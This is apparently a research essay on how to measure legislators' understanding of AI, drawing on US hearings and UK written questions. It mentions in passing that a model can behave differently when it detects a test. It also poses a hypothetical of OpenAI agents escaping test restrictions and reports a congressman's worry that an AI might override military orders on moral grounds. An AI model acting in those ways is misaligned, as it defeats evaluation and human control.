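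A committee's access to expertise also affects which witnesses it invites. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technologies. Committees that had relied most on advice from within Congress then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. A fall in the number of experts at AI hearings could therefore result from a cut in staff who know whom to invite, even if members are just as curious.

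The best figures for AI come from Stanford HAI, which counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017 and 102 in 2025. The mix of witnesses also changed. The table compares it with the average for hearings on all subjects, which I calculated from the categories that Ban and colleagues used. Their categories do not match Stanford HAI's exactly.

| Share of witnesses | All hearings, 1960–2018 | AI hearings, 2017–18 | AI hearings, 2025 |
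|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 17% | 13% | 37% |
| Government | 36% | 35% | 10% |
| Academia | 8%, including think tanks | 26% | 15% |
| Other | 39% | 26% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses in 2025, but the "other" category, which includes charities and civil society groups, was slightly larger. The 2025 shares imply about 39 witnesses in "other", 38 from industry, 15 academics and 10 from government. The 2017–18 shares rest on very few people and are consistent with a total as small as 23 witnesses, three of them from industry.

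The rise in industry's share of witnesses is large enough to matter despite the small numbers. Companies train most of the leading models, according to Stanford HAI, so committees have good reason to question them. But more of what members hear now comes from people with a stake in the law they are considering. With only ten government witnesses in a year, hearings on AI are also weak evidence of what the executive branch knows.

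### Did industry teach senators what AI is?

Rachel Leach argues in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that industry shaped how senators understood AI at Blumenthal's six hearings, which produced 15 hours of testimony. Leach coded the transcripts statement by statement and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies building AI are defending American values against rivals such as China.

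Leach argues that these beliefs narrow the choices senators consider. A senator who is sure that AI will cure diseases may think the benefits justify present harms, such as discrimination or the energy use of data centres. One who thinks AI is unstoppable will not try to slow it down, and one who thinks regulation helps China will see light regulation as a patriotic duty. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for example, asked the subcommittee for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

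The witness list gives this argument some support, but less than Leach claims. Leach writes that industry representatives were ten of sixteen participants, or 63 per cent, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. Leach labels eight of these, or 38 per cent, as tech industry alone. Including the three labelled as tech industry combined with academia or ethics research raises industry's share to 52 per cent.

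The order of events is a bigger problem. To show that senators adopted industry's belief in inevitability, Leach quotes William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA, who told the subcommittee that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also presents Senator Chris Coons as taking up the theme of national rivalry from industry, but Coons spoke at the first hearing, and the two witnesses Leach quotes on foreign competition testified at the third and fifth. (Leach's text places Dally's remark on foreign competition at the first hearing, but the appendix lists him only at the third.) The full transcripts may contain better pairs, and companies can influence senators through lobbying long before a hearing, but these quotations don't show who influenced whom.

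Leach also counts some political judgements as misunderstandings. One is Blumenthal's remark that a pause was not going to happen. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a pause. Blumenthal had heard the case for one and doubted that it would succeed. He then compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which sounds more like an argument for rules than against them. What counts as a misunderstanding also depends on the researcher's own views. Leach holds that AI models copy and predict but never learn, which many AI researchers reject, so a senator who disagrees with Leach has not necessarily misunderstood AI.

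The evidence that hearings inform legislators has a different gap, because it concerns the information supplied to members, who may not absorb it. Ban and colleagues show that committees choose well-informed witnesses under certain conditions, and Eldes and colleagues show that members ask for and present facts even when they are hostile. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) use hearings to track how Congress processes information, reasoning that hearings spread it through the institution. Eldes and colleagues state that they studied attempts to bring out information, whether or not these succeeded.

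An industry group has offered the most optimistic account. Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) reports an AI topic analysis of what lawmakers said at 28 hearings that year. Republicans were far more likely to talk about China and American competitiveness, and Democrats about discrimination, misinformation and jobs. Early in the year lawmakers were discussing a new federal agency for AI, but by December they had moved towards risk-based rules for each sector. The group's policy manager, Ruth Whittaker, concluded that Congress had "made the effort to get up to speed on AI".

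Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as a tech industry coalition, has corporate partners but says they have no vote or veto over its positions. It had also lobbied one of the committees involved. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023, the group sent the senators a letter with its recommendations. Its chief executive said the senators had an early sense of AI's risks but "less vision for the positive difference AI can make", according to the group's *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*.

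The party differences are plausible, and anyone with the transcripts could check them. The conclusion about learning is much weaker, because a senator can switch from one kind of regulation to another without learning anything. IBM had asked for regulation by use, and Leach would probably see the shift as evidence that industry had won the argument. To choose between the two accounts, a researcher needs to know whether members' statements about AI became more accurate, and whether the improvement can be traced to something they heard.

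### A measure of uptake

Uptake means that a member later uses a concept introduced by a witness, correctly and without prompting. It is a stricter test than similarity between members' and witnesses' statements, because members may have agreed with the witnesses before inviting them. Irani and colleagues found that Republicans' arguments on abortion were more similar to witnesses' arguments when Republicans controlled the House and so chose most of the witnesses.

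Researchers can measure uptake in five steps:

1. List the specific concepts that each witness explains, with any qualification the witness attached. "AI is powerful" is too vague to trace. The idea that a model can behave differently when it detects a test would do.
2. Search the member's earlier speeches, questions and opening statements for each concept, and discard any that the member already used.
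3. Search the same member's later words on other occasions, including questions for the record.
4. Check whether somebody else raised the concept earlier in the later session. If so, the member may only have been reacting.
5. Compare the member's version with the witness's version and with what experts knew at the time.

A member's later use of a concept from testimony could be coded as absent, repetition of the term alone, use that loses or distorts part of the meaning, or correct use. Correct application to a case the witness never mentioned deserves a separate note, because staff notes from the hearing would not be enough to produce it.

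At the first of Blumenthal's hearings, on 16 May 2023, Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with problems such as climate change and curing cancer. He added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." Blumenthal chaired the hearing, and *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, lists his opening statement. At the second hearing, in July, Blumenthal spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and named curing cancer, screening X-rays and new technology to help stop climate change.

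| Test | Result for Blumenthal |
|---|---|
| Did he hear the witness? | Yes, he chaired the hearing |
| Was the concept new to him? | Doubtful. The hope that AI would help cure diseases was common, and Durbin raised drug discovery at the first hearing |
| Did he use it unprompted? | Probably. He remarked that the hearing had not said much about AI's uses |
| Did he use it correctly? | In part. He left out Altman's warning that current systems could not do these things |

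Blumenthal's statement should be coded as a use that loses part of the meaning. Leach cites the two statements as evidence that senators drop the qualifications that industry witnesses include, which fairly describes this pair. But the case against Blumenthal is not conclusive, because AI could already screen X-rays in 2023 and he described the climate example as technology still to be developed. Only his remark about cancer clearly presents a hope as a present use. The pair also doesn't show that he got the idea from Altman, so it should not be counted as learning or as proof that Altman misled him.

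One pair of statements is very weak evidence about a committee. A proper study would trace dozens of concepts through many members and include a comparison group, since everyone hears words such as "deepfake" in the news. Suppose 8 of the 20 members who attended a hearing later use a concept correctly, as do 12 of 40 members of similar committees who did not attend. The rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the hearing can account for at most about 10 points of the first figure. It may account for less, because members who attend AI hearings are probably already more interested in AI.

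Uptake will also miss a lot of learning, because a member may understand a concept and never have a reason to mention it. A measured rate is best read as a minimum, and changes in it are informative only if members had similar opportunities to speak in both periods.

### What the American record omits

Official transcripts often appear late or not at all, which can distort trends. Ban and colleagues found that their figures for 2017 and 2018, the last two years of their data, were incomplete because Congress had not yet released every hearing. Transcript counts therefore tend to fall in the latest years. If 40 hearings took place in each of two years, and 90 per cent of transcripts are available for the first year but only half for the second, the count drops from 36 to 20. Counting hearings from committees' own lists avoids this and shows which transcripts are missing.

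Unofficial transcripts fill some of the gap. Tech Policy Press, a website about technology and democracy, publishes them soon after major hearings, and Leach relied on it for three of the six. Its transcripts differ slightly from the official ones. In its *Transcript* of the House science committee's hearing in June 2023, the chairman says that applications like ChatGPT "have given, taken the world by storm", while the official transcript leaves out the false start. The site advises readers to check exact quotations against the video, and labels its transcript of the last of Blumenthal's hearings "lightly edited". Either version is good enough for coding concepts, but a study that treats hesitation as a sign of unscripted speech would have to use the video.

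Official printed records can be incomplete. The U.S. House of Representatives print of one AI hearing from the 2023–24 Congress contains the witnesses' oral statements but refers readers to a separate online repository for the written ones. Committees also do not always print questions for the record, which is a more serious loss because members and agencies have time to be precise in them. When the record contains no reply from a witness, members may have asked that person nothing, or the reply may have arrived too late. Researchers should check committee websites and ask staff before they code a blank as a lack of interest.

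Closed meetings leave almost no record to code. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held three educational briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. That autumn it held a series of closed forums with company executives, researchers and others. These were among the most concentrated attempts to teach senators about AI. They affect the uptake measure because any concept that a senator used from that summer onwards, including those in Blumenthal's July remarks, could have come from a briefing whose content outsiders cannot see.

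Accounts by outsiders disagree about how useful the forums were. Before the first one, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, said it was a gathering for people who wanted pictures with tech celebrities and would not help anyone understand AI (Fortune, 2023). In December a participant told Fortune that he had been surprised by "how strong the questions were and how well-informed the senators were". He also saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. Whittaker was judging by the guest list, and the participant had a reason to be polite about his hosts. The number of staff is the most useful detail, since staff write many of the questions that later appear in the public record.

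Informal sessions are another gap in the record. On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI with company executives, academics and policy specialists. Committees need not publish transcripts of roundtables, which are not formal hearings. A news report that Newsday carried is easy to find, and the Office of Rep. Dave Min reproduces it in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". John McGuire of Virginia worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had judged the action immoral. James Walkinshaw, also of Virginia, was concerned about federal workers putting sensitive government data into chatbots.

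The report is good evidence that members of both parties raised serious risks, including human extinction, outside a formal hearing. McGuire's concern includes a mechanism, which would put it at level 4 of the depth scale. But a journalist chose one or two remarks from each of eight members, presumably the most striking, so the report doesn't show what share of the discussion was about risk or how members responded to the answers. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members that he did not think AI would kill us, then urged the government to fund research on AI safety. A transcript would show whether anyone asked him why the research was needed.

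## When the record changes but understanding does not

A study could find that MPs asked more questions about AI in 2026 than in 2024, and more detailed ones, even if no MP knew any more about AI. Between those years the House of Commons changed how it handles questions, and an election replaced many of the people who ask them. Either change could produce that result.

Some of the growth in questions is unrelated to any particular subject. The daily number of written questions nearly doubled between late 2024 and late 2025, and the Hansard Society found that early day motions rose from 8.4 to 15.3 per sitting day over the same period. These are short motions that MPs publish to draw attention to a cause, and the House rarely debates them. Ministers do not reply to them in writing, so poor answers can't explain the increase in motions.

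In November 2025 the Commons Procedure Committee, which reviews how the House works, opened an inquiry into written questions. The MPs, clerks and ministers who gave evidence described several causes of change in the record, and a study of AI questions has to rule out each of them.

### Clerks query fewer questions

Clerks in the Table Office can query a question with the member before they send it to a department. In June 2026 Nick Beech, a senior clerk, told the Procedure Committee that clerks had historically queried 25 per cent of questions, but queried 15 per cent in the 2024–26 session and 6 per cent in the session that had just begun. The rules had not changed, but the clerks had decided to apply them more lightly as volumes rose. Ten years earlier, Beech's manager had regarded 30 good questions a day as a useful contribution from one clerk, and by 2026 the figure was 130. Even a clerk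 who did nothing else in an eight-hour day would have less than four minutes for each question, down from 16.

The official figures do not show such a steady fall. The first five rows below come from an answer in the UK Parliament record, and the last two from Beech.

| Period | Share of questions that clerks queried |
|---|---|
| 2019–21 session | 11.5% |
| 2021–22 session | 7.3% |
| 2022–23 session | 13.8% |
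| 2023–24 session | 21.1% |
| July 2024 to July 2025 | 19.1% |
| 2024–26 session as a whole | 15% |
| First weeks of the 2026–27 session | 6% |

No session since 2019 comes close to 25 per cent, so Beech may have had an earlier period in mind. A study comparing 2023–24 with 2026 would cover a large fall in querying, but one starting in 2021–22 would cover almost none. If MPs submitted about 130,000 questions in the 2024–26 session, an average of 15 per cent implies that clerks queried only about 10 per cent after July 2025.

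Even the official figures are uncertain. In September 2023 the House of Commons Commission told an MP that the Table Office's software did not record queries separately, according to the UK Parliament record. It offered 3 July 2023 as a representative day. Clerks queried 63 of the 298 questions they processed that day, or 21 per cent, well above the 13.8 per cent the Commission later gave for the session. The 6 per cent figure covers only a few weeks, when the previous session's blocks had expired and clerks had fewer reasons to query questions.

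The figures for 3 July 2023 also allow a rough estimate of how many questions clerks' queries keep out of the record. Of the 63 queried questions, 28 were published, members withdrew 12, and 23 were still unresolved when the Commission replied. Between 19 and 56 per cent of queried questions therefore never appeared. If the higher figure is right, a fall in the query rate from 25 to 6 per cent would cut the number of questions removed from about 14 to about three in every 100 submitted. Published questions would then rise by about 12 per cent even if MPs submitted the same questions. With the lower figure, the rise would be about 4 per cent. Lighter filtering therefore can't explain most of the growth in questions, but it could account for a modest rise in questions about AI.

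Lighter filtering could make questions about AI look either shallower or deeper. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Table Office relating to Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), a summary of letters between the committee and the Table Office, clerks mostly query questions because they are unclear, argumentative or repetitive, fall outside a minister's responsibilities, or touch on a blocked subject. If clerks let more unclear questions through, the average question about AI will look shallower. But Beech said that he does not let through questions he does not understand, and that he had queried one that morning because he knew too little about how springs are made. He could easily have queried a technical question about AI for the same reason, so lighter filtering may also let more technical questions reach the record.

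The rule that questions must have a factual basis especially matters for the depth scale, because a question can reach level 4 by citing evidence. Under *Erskine May*, newspaper extracts are not admissible. In October 2025 the Table Office told the committee that it had relaxed the factual-basis rule in recent months. If clerks now accept questions about press reports of AI incidents that they would once have sent back, the share of level 4 questions could rise. It could also fall if members stop including evidence because they no longer expect clerks to ask for it.

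Researchers cannot reconstruct these decisions in detail. The Commission refused an MP's request to publish the Table Office's internal guidance, because the documents record an "evolving approach to editing questions" (UK Parliament). It had earlier said it could not break down the queries by party (UK Parliament), so a breakdown by subject seems unlikely.

As with ministerial answers, the best control is questions on other subjects, in this case technical ones such as gene editing or nuclear power. Suppose the share of AI questions at level 4 or 5 rises from 12 to 18 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while the share for the other subjects rises from 11 to 16. Only one of the six points is specific to AI. The researcher should also mark the start of each session on the graph, because a jump on every subject at that point would suggest that clerks had changed their practice.

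### A tool that finds repeated questions

Since May 2026 clerks have used an AI tool that lists earlier questions at least 80 per cent similar to a new one. Farrah Bhatti told the committee that duplicates had always existed but had been hard to spot, because each clerk relied on search tools and memory. Members usually withdraw a duplicate once a clerk points it out.

This should reduce how often members repeat their own AI questions. The remaining questions could also look more varied, and perhaps deeper, because members repeat vague questions as well as precise ones. A researcher who saw fewer but better AI questions from the summer of 2026 might credit MPs with an improvement caused by the software.

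To check, the researcher can compare every question in the series with earlier questions to the same department and calculate what share are near-copies. If that share falls sharply across all subjects from May 2026, the tool is the likely cause. The researcher can then remove near-copies from every year using the same cutoff, which need not match the clerks' own. Questions on the same subject before and after a major event should stay, because the rules allow members to ask again when circumstances have changed.

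### Who writes the questions

Edward Morello, a Liberal Democrat MP who had submitted about 1,700 questions since the 2024 election, told the Procedure Committee that it should have called his chief of staff, who writes most of them. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative who had reportedly submitted more than any other MP, said that he wrote all of his own, from notes on his phone. The public record shows both men's questions in the same form. According to Beyond the Vote, nine members and 131 staff attended the Table Office's training sessions after the election, which suggests that Morello's arrangement is common.

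MPs also receive suggestions for questions from outside their offices. Alex Burghart, a Conservative frontbencher, told the Procedure Committee that people in the party outside Parliament sometimes suggest questions to him. Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrat chief whip, said charities and other organisations see suggesting questions as a key part of their work with MPs. Both insisted the member decides whether to ask. Sir Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, told the committee that he had no evidence of third parties submitting questions themselves, which he said would be entirely inappropriate.

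Questions supplied by outside groups tend to raise measured depth, but they are still evidence of attention, because the member chose to submit them. Groups that campaign on AI risk have the same reasons as other groups to offer questions to MPs, so a study of AI risk should check for shared wording before interpreting any rise in depth.

The test uses the five-word sequences described earlier for finding reused answers:

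1. Remove the opening address and stock phrases such as "what assessment he has made of".
2. Break the rest of each question into five-word sequences, and keep only those that are rare across all written questions.
3. Look for different members who used the same rare sequences within a few weeks of each other.
4. Search for those sequences in campaign groups' briefings, template letters and party press releases, and check which came first.
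5. Repeat the search on an equal number of questions about other subjects, to see how much shared wording is normal.

The last step is necessary because members also pick up each other's wording. Neil Duncan-Jordan, a Labour MP elected in 2024, told the committee that he had learned to write questions by copying what others had done, and that he had accepted the clerks' suggested rewording about nine times out of ten. Some shared wording therefore comes from the Table Office. Step 4 provides the strongest evidence, since a rare phrase that appears in a group's briefing on Monday and in 20 MPs' questions by Friday very likely came from the briefing.

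Suppose a half-year contains 200 questions about AI risk, and the test finds 24 from different members that share most of their wording. All 24 are at level 5, along with 20 of the other 176. Level 5 questions make up 22 per cent of the total, but about 12 per cent if the researcher counts the shared text once. Both figures are worth reporting because 24 members did press the government on the point, but the question's precision came from one author.

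### How much AI drafting contributes

Members and the government disagree about whether AI explains much of the growth in questions. Campbell said there was a concern that AI was generating questions, which might be one reason for the rise. The Hansard Society also listed AI as a possible factor. In June 2026 the committee asked five backbenchers whether they used AI to draft questions, and all five said no. Morello and Obese-Jecty thought instructing a chatbot would take longer than writing the question, and Morello called the idea that MPs were all using AI an "outrageous Government claim". Chamberlain had asked her frontbench colleagues, and none used it for drafting.

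These denials are weak evidence about the other 640 or so MPs. Witnesses who speak in public have a reason to present their questions as their own, and Morello's staff write most of his. The suspicions are no stronger as evidence, since neither Campbell nor the Hansard Society gave figures.

Freedom of information requests are the nearest comparison. Ben Worthy of Birkbeck, University of London, told the Procedure Committee that he had surveyed the local government officials who handle them. They estimated that AI had helped with 5 per cent of requests in January 2025 and 11 per cent a year later. If AI also helped with 11 per cent of written questions in the second half of 2025, and none of those questions would otherwise have existed, it would have added about 4,200 questions, or roughly a quarter of the increase over the second half of 2024. The true contribution at that rate would be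 smaller, because some of those questions would have been asked anyway. MPs' offices may use AI much more or much less than the public does, but AI use would have to be far more common in Parliament to explain most of the increase.

AI drafting could raise the depth of questions as well as their number. Some officials in Worthy's survey said AI had made requests more focused, though Worthy also said such requests tended to be more complicated. A model can add a mechanism or the name of a regulation to a question even when the office asking it knows nothing about either.

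Software that claims to detect AI-written text is unlikely to help, because written questions are short and formulaic, and clerks edit them. Members who write their own questions also come to sound alike. Obese-Jecty said he had learned the language the Table Office prefers. The timing and subjects of shared wording are better clues. A campaign tends to produce similar questions on one subject within days, whereas widespread AI drafting would gradually change the length and phrasing of questions on every subject.

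### Opposition, rankings and changes of government

Which party governs strongly affects who asks questions. In late 2025, according to the Hansard Society, MPs from the governing Labour Party who asked questions averaged 34 each, while other askers averaged 124. These averages imply that about 300 Labour MPs asked 27 per cent of the questions and about 225 other MPs asked the rest. None of the 20 most frequent askers was Labour.

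One reason is that questions can wear a government down. Campbell called this "a bit of a trick in opposition" and said that his own party had done it. Government backbenchers have the opposite incentive. Duncan-Jordan recalled that when he and other new MPs arrived, it was suggested that submitting many questions would clog up the government machine. He ignored the suggestion, but others may not have. A low number of AI questions from Labour MPs is therefore weak evidence that they lack interest in AI.

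A change of government can change how AI appears in the record even if no member has changed their mind. Suppose there are two parties, and members of party A describe AI as a risk in 20 per cent of their questions about AI, while members of party B do so in 50 per cent. If the opposition always asks 73 per cent of the questions, the overall share describing AI as a risk is about 28 per cent when A is in opposition and 42 per cent when B is.

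| | B in opposition | A in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions from A | 27% | 73% |
| Share of questions from B | 73% | 27% |
| AI questions that describe it as a risk | 42% | 28% |

A researcher would see concern about AI fall by a third after the election. Giving each party the same weight in both periods removes the effect, because the average would be 35 per cent before and after. This correction assumes that each party keeps describing AI in the same way, but parties often change their emphasis when they move between government and opposition. Chueri and Törnberg found that opposition parties lean towards threat and governing parties towards opportunity. The Liberal Democrats are a useful check in Britain because they were in opposition both before and after July 2024. But their parliamentary party grew, so the comparison should cover only the few members who served in both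 periods.

A member's role also affects what they ask about. Obese-Jecty is a parliamentary aide to the Conservative defence team and said that most of his questions go to the Ministry of Defence. If a member starts asking about AI the week they join their party's science team, the job is a more likely cause than a new interest. The data should record the dates of frontbench appointments.

Some members also ask more questions because other people count them. Campbell spoke of a "questions arms race" in which MPs who ask more appear to be better MPs, and the Procedure Committee was concerned that the number of questions was serving as a performance measure. The Hansard Society mentioned comparisons on sites such as TheyWorkForYou. Alex Parsons of mySociety, which runs the site, told the committee that it stopped listing the numbers on MPs' profile pages in 2020, but that many people believe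 it still does. The site's pages therefore can't have caused a rise that began in 2024, though that belief might have contributed.

A member who wants to ask many questions can easily do so about AI. The phrase "the use of AI in" fits in front of almost any policy area, so one idea can become a level 3 question to every department. A member can also split one question into several. Chamberlain had heard from colleagues that several short questions get more information than one long one. A level 5 question about whether a safety rule covers a particular hazard might then become three questions about the rule, the hazard and the regulator, none of them above level 3. The number of questions triples and the measured depth falls, although the member knows as much as before.

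This kind of splitting shows up in the groups of same-day questions described earlier. If the average group grows from 1.5 questions to 2.5 while the number of groups stays the same, members are splitting their questions more finely, not raising AI on more occasions. Coding each group as a whole corrects for this and for questions that a member sends to many departments.

### New members and old ones

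Chamberlain told the committee that more than half of the House arrived in 2024, and Campbell put the share of MPs with less than six years' experience at 80 per cent. With so many new members, Parliament's engagement with AI could deepen even if no individual MP's did.

Separating the two requires a list of members who served both before and after the election. Suppose a researcher counts the MPs who asked at least one level 4 or 5 question about AI in 2023 and in 2025:

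| Group | MPs | Asked in 2023 | Asked in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served in both years | 300 | 30 (10%) | 36 (12%) |
| Left at the election | 350 | 21 (6%) | – |
| Arrived at the election | 350 | – | 70 (20%) |
| Whole House | 650 | 51 (7.8%) | 106 (16.3%) |

The share of MPs asking detailed questions has more than doubled. If *s* is the share of seats whose members stayed, the change in the overall rate is

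*s* × (stayers' later rate − stayers' earlier rate) + (1 − *s*) × (newcomers' rate − leavers' rate)

Here *s* is 300 ÷ 650, or 0.46. Members who stayed contribute 0.46 × 2, or 0.9 percentage points, and replacement contributes 0.54 × 14, or 7.5. Replacing old members with new ones accounts for 49 of the 55 extra members who asked detailed questions.

Even the stayers' small gain may have little to do with learning. Suppose the rise from 30 to 36 consists of Conservatives going from 5 to 17 after moving into opposition, Labour members going from 22 to 15 after moving into government, and everyone else going from 3 to 4. Only the last group kept the same role, and a change of one person is too small to interpret. Comparing members before and after the 2024 election is therefore a poor way to look for learning. Tracking the same members from 2025 onwards avoids the change of role, though it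 leaves a short series.

Whether the replacement of MPs counts as a bias depends on the claim. A study of whether Parliament scrutinises AI more closely should include new members, but a study of whether MPs have learned from hearings, briefings or events should include only those who stayed.

New MPs can also change the range of subjects. The Scottish National Party lost many seats in 2024, and Chamberlain pointed out that its MPs did not submit questions to several departments because they left devolved matters alone. Health and education are devolved in Scotland, so replacing these MPs with others who question every department could increase the number of questions about AI in hospitals and schools. Burghart suggested that new members also take a while to learn which procedures are useful to them. As they learn how to ask, their questions may become more frequent and more precise in their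 second year, again on every subject.

### A limit on recess questions

In its report of 15 September 2026, the Procedure Committee found that some members used questions for research that their own staff or the Commons Library could do better. It recommended keeping the online limit for sitting days and introducing limits for recesses. Members would be allowed to submit 20 questions in a recess of up to a week and ten more for each extra week. According to Self, the limit for the summer of 2026 would have been 70.

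The government backed the limits on 23 November and said that Campbell would put a motion to the House at the earliest opportunity. The House administration said it could introduce them quickly after a vote. The 2011 rule for short recesses was still in force on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Written questions and answers* (2026). A study should record the date the new limits take effect, because the series before and after will not be comparable.

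The break in the record could be large. MPs submitted almost 6,500 questions over the summer recess of 2026, compared with no more than 2,000 in any year before 2025, and seven MPs accounted for more than half of them. Under the limit, those seven could have submitted at most 490, so the total would have fallen by at least 2,700, or about 40 per cent. Obese-Jecty accused the government of "hiding from parliamentary scrutiny". Most heavy askers belong to the opposition, so the limits would also change the balance of parties in the record.

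Limits on questions could also make AI incidents look less important to MPs. If OpenAI's agents had escaped their test restrictions during a summer when the limit was in force, members who had used up their allowance could not have asked about it online until the House returned. Some would have written to ministers instead. Morello warned the committee that limits might simply replace questions with letters and freedom of information requests, which are much harder for researchers to collect.

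To make the years comparable, a researcher can apply the new limit to the old ones. For each earlier summer of similar length, the researcher would randomly draw up to 70 of each member's recess questions, repeat the draw many times and average the results. A member who submitted 1,000 questions, 100 of them about AI, would contribute seven AI questions on average. The researcher would first have to identify the recess questions, which can be difficult. In the summer of 2025 clerks processed only 3,695 of the 4,641 questions submitted, and the Hansard Society reported that some entered the record on later sitting days. If one member's questions on those days exceed the normal limit of 20, the excess may come from this backlog.

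The Procedure Committee also recommends that Parliament's website publish monthly figures on each department's performance, and that answers match what departments release under freedom of information. If departments comply, their answers about AI could become faster and more informative from one month to the next without any official learning more about AI. Answers on other subjects are again the best comparison.

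The table lists each change, its likely effect on a study of AI questions, and how to recognise and correct for it.

| What changes | Likely effect | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks query fewer questions | Raises counts by perhaps 4 to 12 per cent; depth could go either way | A jump at the start of a session on every subject | Compare AI with other technical subjects |
| Clerks find more repeats with the AI tool | Lowers counts; may raise depth | Fewer near-copies from May 2026 | Remove near-copies from every year with one cutoff |
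| Outside groups supply questions | Raises counts and depth | Several members use the same rare wording within days | Report results with and without the shared text counted once |
| Members draft with AI | Raises counts and possibly depth | Gradual changes in length and phrasing on every subject | Compare AI with other subjects |
| Members seek volume or split questions | Raises counts; lowers depth | One pattern sent to many departments; larger same-day groups | Code each group as one question |
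| Parties change sides | Changes who asks and how they describe AI | Opposite shifts in the old and new governing parties | Give parties fixed weights; check parties that kept the same role |
| New members replace old ones | Can look like learning | Most of the change comes from newcomers | Separate stayers from newcomers |
| The House limits recess questions | Lowers counts, mostly from the opposition | A smaller burst of questions after each recess | Apply the same limit to earlier years |

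## Checking the measure against outside evidence

An aide to Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of the annual defence bill without removing its time stamp. Luna wrote that "most staff use it", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the pasted text had explained precisely how an AI weapon could fail, two coders using the same codebook would both have put it at level 4 of the depth scale, but they would have learned nothing about what Luna knows.

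Agreement between coders shows that a codebook is clear enough for different people to apply in the same way. A measure must also be valid, meaning that it captures what the researcher says it captures. Correcting a language model's errors against expert codes does not help establish validity, because the experts read the same texts as the model. Evidence of validity has to come from outside those texts.

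### Members who should score higher

Members who have served on an AI committee or inquiry have had more chances than most members to learn about AI. If the depth scale measures understanding, they should score higher than their colleagues, and higher after serving than before.

Committee members need to be compared with similar members who did not serve, rather than with members in general, because people who join an AI committee are probably already interested in AI. Suppose 30 per cent of committee members asked a question at level 4 or 5 in the year before an inquiry and 60 per cent in the year after. If the share among similar members who did not serve rose from 30 to 45 per cent, only half of the committee members' gain could be due to the inquiry. Some of that half may come from the committee's specialist staff, so the best evidence is what members say afterwards in other settings,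 which the uptake measure records.

These groups are small. A researcher needs about 40 members in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 30 per cent. With eleven-member Commons committees, the study would have to combine about four. The European Parliament's special committee on AI, known as AIDA, had 33 members. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) used transcripts of its hearings to study how members understood bias in AI. A study of the committee alone cannot show whether its members understood bias better than their colleagues did.

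British parliamentarians who signed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI are another possible group. ControlAI warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and its statement calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of whom sat at Westminster, as lgonza reported in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. (Two members of a community that works with ControlAI wrote the report.) *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, by a ControlAI campaigner, treats a public stance as a "verifiable signal" that a member understands the issue.

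Signing is better evidence of agreement than of understanding. The statement begins by reporting what Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said, so a member could sign because they trust those people. About half of the members who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Some of the other half, who heard the same briefing, may have understood it just as well and disagreed. A good test would compare members who signed, members who declined and members ControlAI had not yet met, using the date of each member's briefing. A single start date would not work, because the briefings began in September 2024, only two months after more than half of MPs had entered the Commons.

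Because ControlAI also gives members arguments and wording, the test should count only ideas that they apply to cases outside the briefing.

### Surveys of legislators

Researchers can survey members without going through clerks or departments. Several organisations have surveyed legislators about AI, but none of the surveys below tested what the legislators knew.

| Survey | Replies | Share of those eligible | Main result |
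|---|---|---|---|
| US state legislators, December 2021 to early 2022 | 129 | About 2% | 65% preferred to start regulating AI now |
| British MPs, May 2023 | 108 | 17% | 23% felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society |
| British MPs, early 2026 | 102 | 16% | 59% chose a safety or security argument as the most likely to persuade MPs against wider use of AI |
| Ohio legislators, March 2026 | 40 | 30% | 38% were undecided on whether government should use AI more |

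The state survey comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, who emailed all 7,355 state legislators and got replies from offices in 44 states. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample but 54 per cent of legislators, and Democrats 33 per cent of the sample but 45 per cent of legislators. This is a larger imbalance than the paper suggests when it calls the sample fairly representative, with slightly more Republicans. Staff could reply on a legislator's behalf. People interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply, and this matters a great deal because 98 per cent did not respond.

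YouGov carried out the 2023 survey for the AI policy network Appraise. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) also reports that 44 per cent of MPs felt optimistic about AI. Only 6 per cent thought existing regulators had the skills to govern it, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The 23 per cent figure is the closest thing to a baseline for the Commons, but it measures confidence rather than understanding. It could fall as MPs learn more, because those who discover how much experts disagree about AI may feel less informed.

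The figure is also imprecise. With about 105 replies in each survey, the share would have to rise from 23 to about 40 per cent for a repeat survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

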